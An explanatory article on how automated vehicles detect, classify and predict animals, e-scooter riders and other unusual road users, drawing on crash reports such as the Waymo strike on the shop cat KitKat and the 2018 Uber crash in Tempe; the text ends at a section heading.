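# Unusual road users and deceptive scenes in automated driving: animals, scooters, and trucks that move in unexpected ways

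## How an automated vehicle recognises and anticipates other road users

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer does some or all of the driving. The computer must detect nearby road users, classify them, and predict where each will be a few seconds from now. It does this mostly with machine-learning models trained on recorded driving, in which cars, pedestrians and cyclists appear constantly, but deer, e-scooter riders and trucks swinging wide across two lanes appear rarely or never. Engineers call these rare situations edge cases or corner cases. In early 2026, the technology news outlet Tech Brew described them as still a barrier to widespread use of driverless vehicles.

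### Robotaxis and supervised driver assistance

Evidence about these failures comes from two kinds of vehicle, which differ in who is responsible for watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system steers, controls speed or does both, and a human driver must supervise throughout. SAE International calls these "driver support systems", though "driver assistance" is more common. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADSs), which do the whole driving task. Levels 3 and 4 do so only under set conditions, such as certain areas, roads or weather; Level 5 has no such limit. A Level 3 system can still ask a human to take over. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano,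 Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a Level 4 system as responsible for the entire task without relying on immediate human intervention. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues work at Waymo, a US company whose robotaxis are Level 4.

An SAE level describes the feature that is switched on, so one car can change level during a trip. The level also depends on the role the designers intended for the driver, so SAE still considers someone who stops watching the road while Level 1 cruise control is running to be the driver. The levels exclude automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment.

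From outside, it can be hard to tell whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance or automated driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a system that can do nearly all city driving while the driver watches, ready to take control. The paper uses the industry label "L2++" for it, which is not an SAE level. In June 2025 Tesla also launched a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, built on the same Full Self-Driving software, so records can list Tesla under both categories.

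Failure rates from driver-assistance systems are poor evidence about robotaxis, and vice versa. Under driver assistance, a missed animal leads to a crash only if the supervising driver also fails to react in time, so attentive drivers can keep many misses out of the crash record. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel lacks that protection. The hardware also differs, since Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar while Tesla uses cameras alone.

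### What the sensors measure

A camera records colour, texture and lettering, which makes it the best sensor for identifying objects. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, rates the ability to classify objects as very high for cameras, moderate for lidar and low for radar. Software has to infer distance from a single image, however, using cues such as apparent size, and Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* notes that cameras can make objects appear nearer or farther than they are. Darkness and direct sun also degrade the image, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025).

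Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, out and back, and the surface it hit is 30 metres away. Millions of echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. Waymo (2021) said its lidar had a range of up to 300 metres. Heavy rain and fog scatter the pulses, and shapes become harder to make out at long range. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists poor lighting as a weakness, which seems doubtful because lidar supplies its own light.

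Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and, from the change in the echo's frequency, how fast it is approaching or receding. It still works in rain, fog and snow, but its image is coarse. According to Popular Science, for example, radar cannot tell an old tyre from a living animal. Waymo (2026) says its newest imaging radar tracks size as well as distance and velocity, which would reduce this limitation, though this is the company's account of its own product.

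Most robotaxi developers combine cameras, radar and lidar, which is called sensor fusion. A camera may identify a deer that radar detects only as a moving object, while radar measures its speed, which the camera would have to estimate. A car with only cameras must work out an object's type, distance and speed from images.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

In the classic design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez call the modular pipeline, separate pieces of software run in sequence, each passing its results to the next. Perception turns sensor data into a list or map of what is around the vehicle, starting with detection. A detector takes in an image or a point cloud and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score for whether it contains an object. The software usually ignores boxes that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more faint or half-hidden objects but also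 lets in more shadows and litter.

Classification assigns each object a type, usually from a short fixed list. Waymo's public motion dataset labels only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, although the company cautions that its public data do not reflect the full capabilities of its cars. *nuScenes* (2020), another public dataset, labels animals and people on personal mobility devices, but its detection and tracking tasks exclude both by mapping them to "void". *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) found that some open image datasets group pedestrians and riders as "person" or omit e-scooters.

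Tracking links detections of the same object over time. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) divides the task into detecting objects in the current frame, predicting where each known object should have moved, and matching the two. In the simplest case, the predicted position is the old position plus velocity times elapsed time. At ten frames a second, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second should appear half a metre further along in each new frame. If the cyclist swerves abruptly or is briefly hidden by a parked van, the match can fail, and the system may then treat the cyclist as a new object. *IMM-MOT* (2025) is designed to handle changes in movement by running four motion models at once (constant velocity, constant acceleration, and two with a constant rate of turn) and adjusting the weight given to each as the object's behaviour changes.

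Prediction then estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a confidence value for each. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and a control module converts these into steering, throttle and braking commands.

The planning system can't stop the car every time something is uncertain, because braking can also be dangerous. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, gave Popular Science the example of a foam cooler falling from a truck on a busy highway. Braking hard would avoid the cooler but might cause a tailgating driver to hit the car from behind.

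### Five ways the chain can fail

Errors with unusual road users enter the chain in five main ways:

1. The object is not detected. A dark animal on an unlit road produces no box with a high enough score.
2. The object gets the wrong type. The system labels an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian.
3. The track is lost. A motorcyclist passes behind a van and comes out as a new object with no history.
4. The motion is wrongly predicted. A long truck swings left to make room for a right turn, and the system expects it to carry on left.
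5. The system accepts a phantom object as real. A stop sign in an advertisement on the back of a bus, an example from Waymo's 2021 account, passes for a sign at the roadside.

One error often leads to another. A system that misclassifies a road user may then mispredict how it will move, and a system that loses track of one also loses the speed history it needs for prediction. A collision report written from outside the vehicle may not show which error came first, and finding out usually requires the vehicle's internal logs. The list also leaves out errors in planning alone, such as when a system correctly locates and identifies a dog but still passes too close to it.

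### Why the assigned type matters

An automated vehicle's assumptions about an object's speed, turning ability and behaviour depend on the object's type. Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, built a prediction model with separate network layers for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They doubted that a network could learn such different behaviour from a label alone, and they expected a single shared layer to concentrate on vehicles, which dominate the data. Each type also has its own kinematic model, a set of equations that limits how it can move.

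Engineers often represent wheeled road users, including cars, with the "bicycle model", which reduces the vehicle to one front and one rear wheel. Its heading changes at a rate of (*v* / *L*) tan *δ*, where *v* is speed, *L* the distance between the wheels and *δ* the steering angle. In this model, a vehicle cannot turn while stationary and can never move straight sideways. For pedestrians, Baden and colleagues preferred a "double integrator", which allows a limited acceleration in any direction, so that a person can stop, sidestep or turn back. If the system misclassifies a rider, it therefore considers the wrong set of possible paths.

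An automated vehicle may mistake an e-scooter rider for a pedestrian, because the rider stands upright on a narrow board that a kerb or a parked car easily hides. Rasch and Pai point out that such a rider may look like a pedestrian from afar yet travel at a cyclist's speed. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) gives the top speed as 45 kilometres per hour.

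In three seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres. A scooter rider covers 15 metres in that time at a moderate 5 metres per second, and more than 37 metres at 45 kilometres per hour. A planner that predicts only 4 metres of movement for a scooter rider may calculate that the rider cannot reach the car's lane in time.

Good tracking limits the harm from a wrong label. After several clean frames, the measured speed no longer fits the label, and a predictor that uses measured speed can extrapolate from it. The label probably matters most when there is little motion history, for instance when a rider emerges from behind a van, or waits at the kerb and then pushes off. Even with the right label, scooter riders are hard to predict because they change direction suddenly. Kusano and colleagues describe a rider who starts crossing the road in a crosswalk, as a pedestrian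 would, then leaves it and enters the car's path.

Type labels can also disrupt tracking. *Multiple Object Detection and Tracking in Panoramic Videos for Cycling Safety Analysis* (2024) describes a tracker, built for video filmed by cyclists, that matches a new detection only to a track of the same or an adjacent type, such as car and truck. This rule stops two different objects from swapping identities as they pass each other, but an object can lose its track if its label flips between types that the rule does not count as adjacent. Scooter users are prone to such flips because they change type when they step off. In Rasch and Pai's labelling scheme, a person riding a scooter is an "e-scooterist", while a person pushing one is a pedestrian next to a scooter.

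Gilroy and colleagues warn that mistaking a pedestrian for a rider, or a rider for a pedestrian, could cause erratic swerving or needless emergency braking, which risks a collision from behind.

### End-to-end models

Many newer systems no longer pass a list of labelled boxes from one module to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute this change to two problems with separate modules. Engineers may tune a perception module to score well on measures that have little to do with driving, and the planner receives a summary that omits information from the original sensor data. An end-to-end model is trained as a whole to map sensor data to driving output, so errors in the final path can be used to correct the earlier stages during training.

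The term "end-to-end" covers very different designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes methods that skip the perception and prediction steps and go directly from a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command to an action. Others learn auxiliary tasks, such as detecting objects, estimating depth or predicting which parts of the road will be occupied. Guan and colleagues stress that many influential systems are of this second kind. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole process from camera input to vehicle controls with a single neural network.

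Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component combines camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects and embeddings, which are learned numerical summaries that aren't limited to a fixed list of object types. A second component, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own path. A separate onboard layer checks that path before the car follows it.

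The five failures can still occur on the road with such systems, but they are harder to diagnose because a model that goes straight from image to action may leave no label or track for an investigator to inspect. Merging the steps might help with a scooter rider, since an embedding could represent "upright but fast" without a scooter label. The model still depends on its training examples, however. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about end-to-end learning in rare situations, but they also say a model that learns by imitating human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse or absent.

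### Unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar conditions and the long tail

A sample is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses this idea to define corner cases instead of listing strange scenes. Let *x* be what the sensor records, *y* the correct label, and *P* the distribution of the training data. A corner case is a new sample for which *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, which means the training data contain practically nothing like it.

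Corner cases can be semantic or covariate. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar scene, as when an animal missing from the training data stands on an ordinary street in daylight. The object's label has a probability near zero, and only one part of the image is unusual. In a covariate corner case, the labels are all familiar but the sensor data as a whole have changed, as when fog covers a street of cars and pedestrians and the model was trained only on clear weather. The two can coincide, as with an unknown animal in fog.

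Under this definition, nothing is inherently a corner case. Fog, for example, stops being one once the training set contains enough foggy images. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier scheme classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

A truck that moves oddly fits the scheme less well, because each image may show a familiar vehicle in familiar light and only the sequence is strange. Schmidt and colleagues define their two kinds for individual samples and leave changes over time to future work. Ed Olson, chief executive of the automated-driving company May Mobility, makes a similar distinction in Tech Brew between perceptual edge cases, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, and edge cases that involve human behaviour and require reasoning. He considers the behavioural ones harder.

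The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but that together a vehicle meets regularly. Waymo says its cars regularly encounter "one-in-a-million events" while driving millions of miles a week. If that means once per million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet each kind of event about twice a week, while a person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once every 83 years. A great many different events are this rare, and a model has few examples of each to learn from.

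How often a road user appears in training data may not match how often it appears on the road. A developer can collect thousands of images of an uncommon animal, and a dataset can leave out a road user that is on every street. How common a road user is also varies by place. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's vehicles met scooter and skateboard riders 8 to 9 times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. For riders passing within 3 metres at more than 5 metres per second, the ratio was 17. A model trained mainly on data from Chandler would have few examples of these riders, who are common in San Francisco.

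## Crash reports involving animals

When an automated vehicle hits an animal, the only public evidence is usually one paragraph that the operating company files with the government, and sometimes a rider's account. There is much more evidence about the Waymo car that killed a shop cat in San Francisco in 2025, because a security camera filmed it and several people saw it happen, but nobody outside Waymo knows what the car's software detected.

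### The death of KitKat

At about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi picked up passengers outside Randa's Market on 16th Street and, as it left, ran over KitKat, a tabby who lived at the shop. Three days later, Waymo said that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that the cat had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds.

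The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes security footage that the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, held back until December. The cat strolled off the pavement and under the front of the waiting car. A woman named Meg Brigman ran to the car, crouched and tried to lure him out, but he retreated further underneath. According to Mission Local (2025), he was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. Brigman then backed away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car pulled out and a rear tyre struck the cat.

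Waymo had already described this sequence in November, before the video came out, in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The agency's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automation. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), Waymo wrote that the cat sat partly under the front right corner of the car, that a pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for the cat, and that the car left after the pedestrian stepped back. The listed speed is 5 mph.

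Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the company left the woman out of its first statement because it did not want to suggest she was to blame. Her explanation doesn't account for the claim that the cat darted under the car "as it was pulling away", when he had been there for about 25 seconds.

### What the video cannot show about the software

The video shows the order of events outside the car, but not whether the software detected the cat, tracked him or registered the bump, which can only be inferred.

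Missy Cummings, who heads the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, bases her explanation on object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In November, she told Mission Local (2025) that automated vehicles "don't have a memory", so anything that goes under the car is "forgotten about immediately". A person could have seen the cat go under, understood that he was still there, and checked before driving off.

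Tracking can carry an object through a short gap in detection, so "no memory" is too strong as a general description of the technology. But developers choose how long a tracker keeps an unseen object, and 25 seconds is far longer than a cyclist spends behind a van. Waymo's software may have dropped the cat's track, kept the track but disregarded it, or never recognised a cat at all. Waymo described the cat's movements in its federal report, so the car's cameras presumably recorded him, but a person reviewing footage can spot an animal that the software missed. Waymo has not released the onboard logs, which would be needed to determine what happened.

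Barna confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath and pointed out that human drivers can't see there either. Industry experts told Mission Local that sensors in that position would soon be too dirty to work. Cummings and Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, linked the case to an October 2023 crash involving a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' automated-driving company. The robotaxi dragged a woman 20 feet because it did not detect her beneath it. The newsletter essay *The Death of KitKat* (Changing Lanes, 2025) adds that lidar typically can't resolve objects closer than 30 to 50 centimetres, so the system has to infer what is right beside the car from what it detected earlier.

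Many readers who commented on Mission Local's December article thought a human driver would not have stayed put. One pointed out that the spot where KitKat slid under the car is not visible from the driver's seat, which weakens Cummings's version of the argument. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), and Cummings says they hit pets "all the time".

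Brigman's behaviour is better evidence that a human driver might have done better. A driver would probably have noticed a worried woman kneeling at the front of the car, and she could have spoken to them. With the robotaxi, she wondered whether to hit a camera or scream. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's physical movements well but that this one probably could not tell that a person crouching and looking underneath might signal a problem. This is consistent with Barna's account that the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path. One commenter replied that a driver might see a stranger shouting at the car as a threat and hurry off. No one has tested how often drivers would wait, so the comparison remains a guess, although a driver would at least have had a chance to understand the warning.

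### Two dogs and two deer

In May 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco. Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* that the dog was off leash and ran out from behind a parked vehicle while the car was doing about 23 mph. Waymo says its system recognised the dog, but the safety driver behind the wheel could not see it coming. According to an online discussion reviewed in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025), neither the car nor the safety driver braked.

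Waymo reconstructed the collision in simulation and compared its car with NIEON, its own model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired. It concluded that the crash was unavoidable. The simulated human faced "the same circumstances", which presumably included the same approach speed. Such a test can show that quicker reactions would not have saved the dog, but not whether a more cautious driver would have passed the parked vehicles more slowly. Waymo has since published a newer human model, ReD, developed with TU Delft, a Dutch university. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver.

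Much less is known about the dog that a Waymo hit on 30 November 2025 in San Francisco's Western Addition. SFist's *Newly Released Video Shows Moment Bodega Cat Was Killed on 16th Street* (2025) reports that the dog ran into the street off leash, and Barna confirmed that it died. The federal filing that appears to match, NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), gives the car's speed as 20 mph and places the animal in its lane, but doesn't mention parked cars or braking. Futurism quoted a passenger who doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but was sure that a human would have reacted differently to "a 'bump' followed by a car full of screaming people".

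In 2024, a Tesla Model 3 hit a deer standing in the middle of the road. In the owner's dashcam footage, which Popular Science covered, the car neither brakes nor swerves. The owner reported that Full Self-Driving was on. The system requires human supervision, but the human did not prevent the collision either. Sayan Mitra suggested that the cameras had too little visual information to detect a grey deer against grey pavement, lined up with the road markings. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco thought that the training data might have lacked deer in that position. Both relied on the footage and had no access to the car's data. The lack of any reaction suggests a perception failure, since a planner would be expected to brake if the system had detected a deer-sized obstacle in its lane.

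At 1:03 am one day in May 2026, a deer ran into the road from the right in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and hit the front right side of a Waymo travelling at 48 mph. A truck towed the car away, and the one passenger, who was not wearing a seat belt, was unhurt. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) omits how far away the deer was when it started to run and whether anything hid it. It also has no information about braking, so the car may have braked late or not at all.

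### Strikes from cover, in the open and under the car

The companies write the narratives in federal crash reports, and an entry is not a finding of fault. Each report gives a single speed, which may already reflect some braking. The cases here are examples and can't show how common each kind of strike is.

Many of the animals came out from behind a parked car. In San Francisco in August 2024, a small dog ran out between two parked cars. The Waymo braked heavily, but a front tyre touched the dog as the car was coming to a stop, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024), which lists a speed of 12 mph. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), a car slowed from around 16 mph and steered left, but a dog kept crossing and ran into its front right side. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11840* (2025) and *Report 30270-11698* (2025), animals appeared in front of Waymos doing 26 and 16 mph on narrow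 Austin streets with cars parked on both sides. Stopped traffic hid an animal in Tempe, Arizona, which came through a gap in the queue and died under a Waymo doing 21 mph in the next lane, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9822* (2025).

NHTSA's *Report 30610-11514* (2025) describes a similar case involving a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. A ball rolled out from between parked cars, giving a brief warning before a dog followed. The car braked at about 13 mph but still trapped the dog underneath, and the operator had to reverse to free it.

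Other animals crossed in the open, as far as the narratives reveal:

- In Los Angeles, an animal ran from the kerb at an intersection. The Waymo slowed from about 28 mph and hit it anyway, as NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026) records.
- A Tesla robotaxi in Austin slowed and steered left for a dog running in from the right. The dog changed course towards the car, and the bumper pushed it into the path of a van. It ran off, then turned back towards the street. The speed in NHTSA's *Report 13781-11787* (2026) is 27 mph.
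- On a Texas freeway at 3:02 am, a Waymo slowed for a raccoon and still hit it at a listed 49 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026).
- In Phoenix, a dog ran at a Waymo that was braking heavily and met the rear of its left side, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8612* (2024). An apparent cat did much the same in the city at 4:37 am with a Waymo doing 35 mph, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120* (2024).

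This second group is less certain, because a narrative can leave out an object that hid the animal. Waymo told Guzman that the dog in the 2023 crash came from behind a parked vehicle, but the filing on that crash, NHTSA's *Report 30531-5770* (2023), records only that the dog ran into the street.

KitKat is the only animal in these narratives that was under a stopped car before the car moved. An October 2024 crash in San Francisco fits none of the groups. A Waymo going 31 mph hit a dog that was lying in the road, apparently after another vehicle had struck it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9177* (2024).

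Changing Lanes argued in late 2025 that robotaxis mostly hit animals at low speed beside the kerb, during pick-ups and drop-offs, and that San Francisco had no documented high-speed strikes. The KitKat crash fits that description, but the 2023 dog crash does not, because the car was travelling at 23 mph. The deer and raccoon crashes have since shown that strikes also happen at nearly 50 mph.

### How far a car needs to stop

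A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels before its brakes take effect plus the distance it travels while braking. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, this is *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*). The table assumes a short delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The last column gives the distance the car travels in 0.4 seconds, the time an animal moving at 5 metres per second takes to reach the car's path from cover 2 metres away.

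| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total to stop | Covered before the animal reaches the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 2 m | 3 m | 5 m | 2.6 m |
| 25 mph | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m | 4.4 m |
| 35 mph | 5 m | 17 m | 22 m | 6.2 m |
| 48 mph | 6 m | 33 m | 39 m | 8.5 m |

In those 0.4 seconds, the brakes work for only a tenth of a second and slow the car by less than 2 mph. The outcome then depends on how far away the car was when the animal appeared. At 25 mph, a car more than 12 metres away can stop. If the car was less than 4.4 metres away, its front has already passed the crossing point, so the animal runs into its side or passes behind it, which is roughly what happened in the two Phoenix cases. Between those distances, the front of the car hits any animal that freezes in the lane. An animal that keeps running has a better chance, because it needs only about another 0.4 seconds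 to clear the car's width.

That danger zone is almost 8 metres long at 25 mph. Eliminating the reaction delay, which no real system can do, would shorten it to 5 metres, while driving at 15 mph with the ordinary delay shortens it to 2.6 metres. At 48 mph, the zone is about 31 metres long.

A collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 gives a rough check on these figures. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) describes how the child came out from behind a tall SUV and the company's car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB, the US body that investigates transport accidents, also gives 17 mph as the approach speed, and reports that the child fell and then walked to the kerb. On the table's assumptions, a car covers 5.9 metres while slowing from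 17 to 6 mph and needs 6.4 metres to stop completely, so half a metre more or a slightly lower speed would have avoided contact.

### Which strikes better perception could prevent

Better perception would help most with an animal that is already in view. The deer in the Tesla crash is the clearest example, because it was standing still in the lane. The injured dog in San Francisco may be another, though the vehicle ahead could have hidden it until late, and a car travelling at 31 mph needs about 18 metres to stop.

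Early detection may not be enough to avoid an animal that crosses in the open. If a deer standing beside the road bolts into the path of a car that is 25 metres away and doing 48 mph, the car will still be doing about 32 mph when it reaches the deer, even if the system had identified the animal from 200 metres. To avoid the deer, the system would have to predict that it might run and slow the car while it was still standing. The Burlingame narrative has too little detail to show whether that was possible.

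Whether a car can avoid an animal that runs out from close cover depends mostly on the car's speed. No sensor on the car can measure a dog hidden behind a van, and once the dog appears, the car may have less than half a second to react. The Zoox case is a partial exception because a ball rolled into the street first, which is a reason to brake, but the dog followed immediately.

To avoid killing KitKat, the car needed to keep the cat in memory or treat the woman's crouching as a reason to wait. Braking distance was not the problem, because the car had been standing still and a car stops from 5 mph in about a metre.

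Slowing for animals can put people at risk. In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo slowed and changed lanes for a dog, and a following car rear-ended it. The Waymo's passenger went to hospital with minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* (2025). Germany's ethics code for automated driving, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, requires systems to accept harm to animals where that prevents injury to people. A planner that follows such a rule will sometimes brake less than it could, so an animal strike without hard braking doesn't prove that the system failed to detect the animal.

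### Why animals are hard to detect and predict

Size is the simplest difficulty. A cat 25 centimetres tall appears a seventh as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at the same distance, so it produces far fewer pixels and lidar echoes. A kerb or a wheel can also hide it. Posture matters because a deer looks different from the side, from the front and with its head down, and a model may have seen few examples of each. Darkness makes detection harder for cameras, although lidar does not depend on daylight. Several of the strikes above happened between 11 pm and 5 am.

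Tran and colleagues found signs of these problems in 15 online videos of automated and driver-assisted road vehicles. In most of them, the system reacted to the animal, and Teslas on Full Self-Driving slowed or steered for deer, bears and smaller animals. But in two videos, Teslas hit stationary deer at night. The dashboard display showed one deer variously as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. A car can still respond correctly when its display is wrong, since another Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its screen. People choose which clips to upload, so the videos can't show how often these systems fail.

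Once the system has detected an animal, it has to predict what the animal will do. Pedestrians tend to follow pavements and crossings, and a cyclist can't move sideways, but a dog can do nearly anything, including turning back, as the one in Austin did. Moura told Mission Local that the software must also predict how an animal will react to the car's own movements. Predictability also varies by species. One expert whom Tran and colleagues interviewed said that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, tend to keep to set paths.

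Volvo's Large Animal Detection System used radar and machine learning to respond to an animal's size, distance and movement. In 2017, its trouble with kangaroos in Australia became known as the "kangaroo problem". Hopping is hard to predict and can also distort distance measurements. A camera system may estimate an animal's distance using the point where its feet meet the road. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground and a kangaroo 20 metres away has its feet half a metre in the air, the line of sight through its feet meets the road 31 metres from the camera. The kangaroo therefore seems to leap 11 metres back and then return as it lands. A tracker using those positions would calculate implausible speeds, an error that lidar avoids.

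### How animals respond to automated vehicles

Little research covers the animals' side of these encounters. Tran and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of animals and autonomous machines of all kinds, but only nine had investigated the interaction directly. Those nine concerned drones, delivery robots, guide dogs and robotic lawnmowers, which often fail to detect hedgehogs. There is little evidence on robotaxis beyond videos, anecdotes and expert opinion.

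The nearest comparison is a survey about delivery robots, cited by Tran and colleagues, of more than 200 dog owners. When the dogs first met a robot, 61% were neutral, 8% avoided it and 9% reacted aggressively. Many of the dogs that reacted badly did not get used to the robots. Pavement robots move slowly and look nothing like cars, so these figures may not apply to road vehicles.

Quiet motors are a more direct concern. Guide dog handlers report that their dogs struggle to judge the speed and direction of electric and hybrid cars, and the Waymos in these crash reports are electric Jaguars. No one knows whether a louder car would have made KitKat run sooner, and any such effect would apply equally to an electric car with a human driver.

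Tran and colleagues interviewed eight experts, who were unsure how animals would adapt to automated cars. An animal used to human drivers may form the wrong expectations of a car that looks the same but behaves differently, and it loses cues such as a driver's gestures or eye contact. Animals that get used to the cars could feel less stress, but they might also be slower to get out of the way. If animals' behaviour changes as robotaxis spread, prediction models trained on how they react to human-driven cars would need new data.

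## Investigations and recalls involving scooters, bicycles and motorcycles

When a crash kills or injures a person, investigators can often obtain the onboard data that is missing from the animal cases. They obtained it after an automated test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The vehicle's software is long out of date, but few public records show so clearly how a car can detect someone for several seconds and still hit them.

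### The 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Uber had fitted it with an experimental ADS, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The ADS first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. A car doing 45 mph needs about 35 metres to stop, on the assumptions used above for animals, so there was plenty of room. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her in that time:

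| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
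| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. A single lidar detection gives a position but no velocity, so after each change the software treated her as a new, stationary object. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have covered about 7 metres in the last 5.2 seconds, nearly two lane widths on that road.

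The typical goals that the software assigned to each type of object were also part of the problem. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever one of these labels lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, although the system could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A longer history therefore might not have saved her unless the software also gave her sideways movement more weight than the goal attached to the wrong label.

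At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer to the right of the woman, whom it had classified as a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency.

### Why the Uber car did not brake

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not warn the operator at that point. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

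If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at a speed in the low 30s mph, because the braking force would have taken more than a second to build up. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that higher limit, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the one-second delay did less harm than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it.

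The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down. The board also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its poor supervision of operators, and listed the pedestrian's drug impairment as a further factor.

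Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was on, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing between intersections, and to brake in an emergency even when a collision was unavoidable. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew which scene the software had to handle.

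### The fallen scooter rider and recall 25E037

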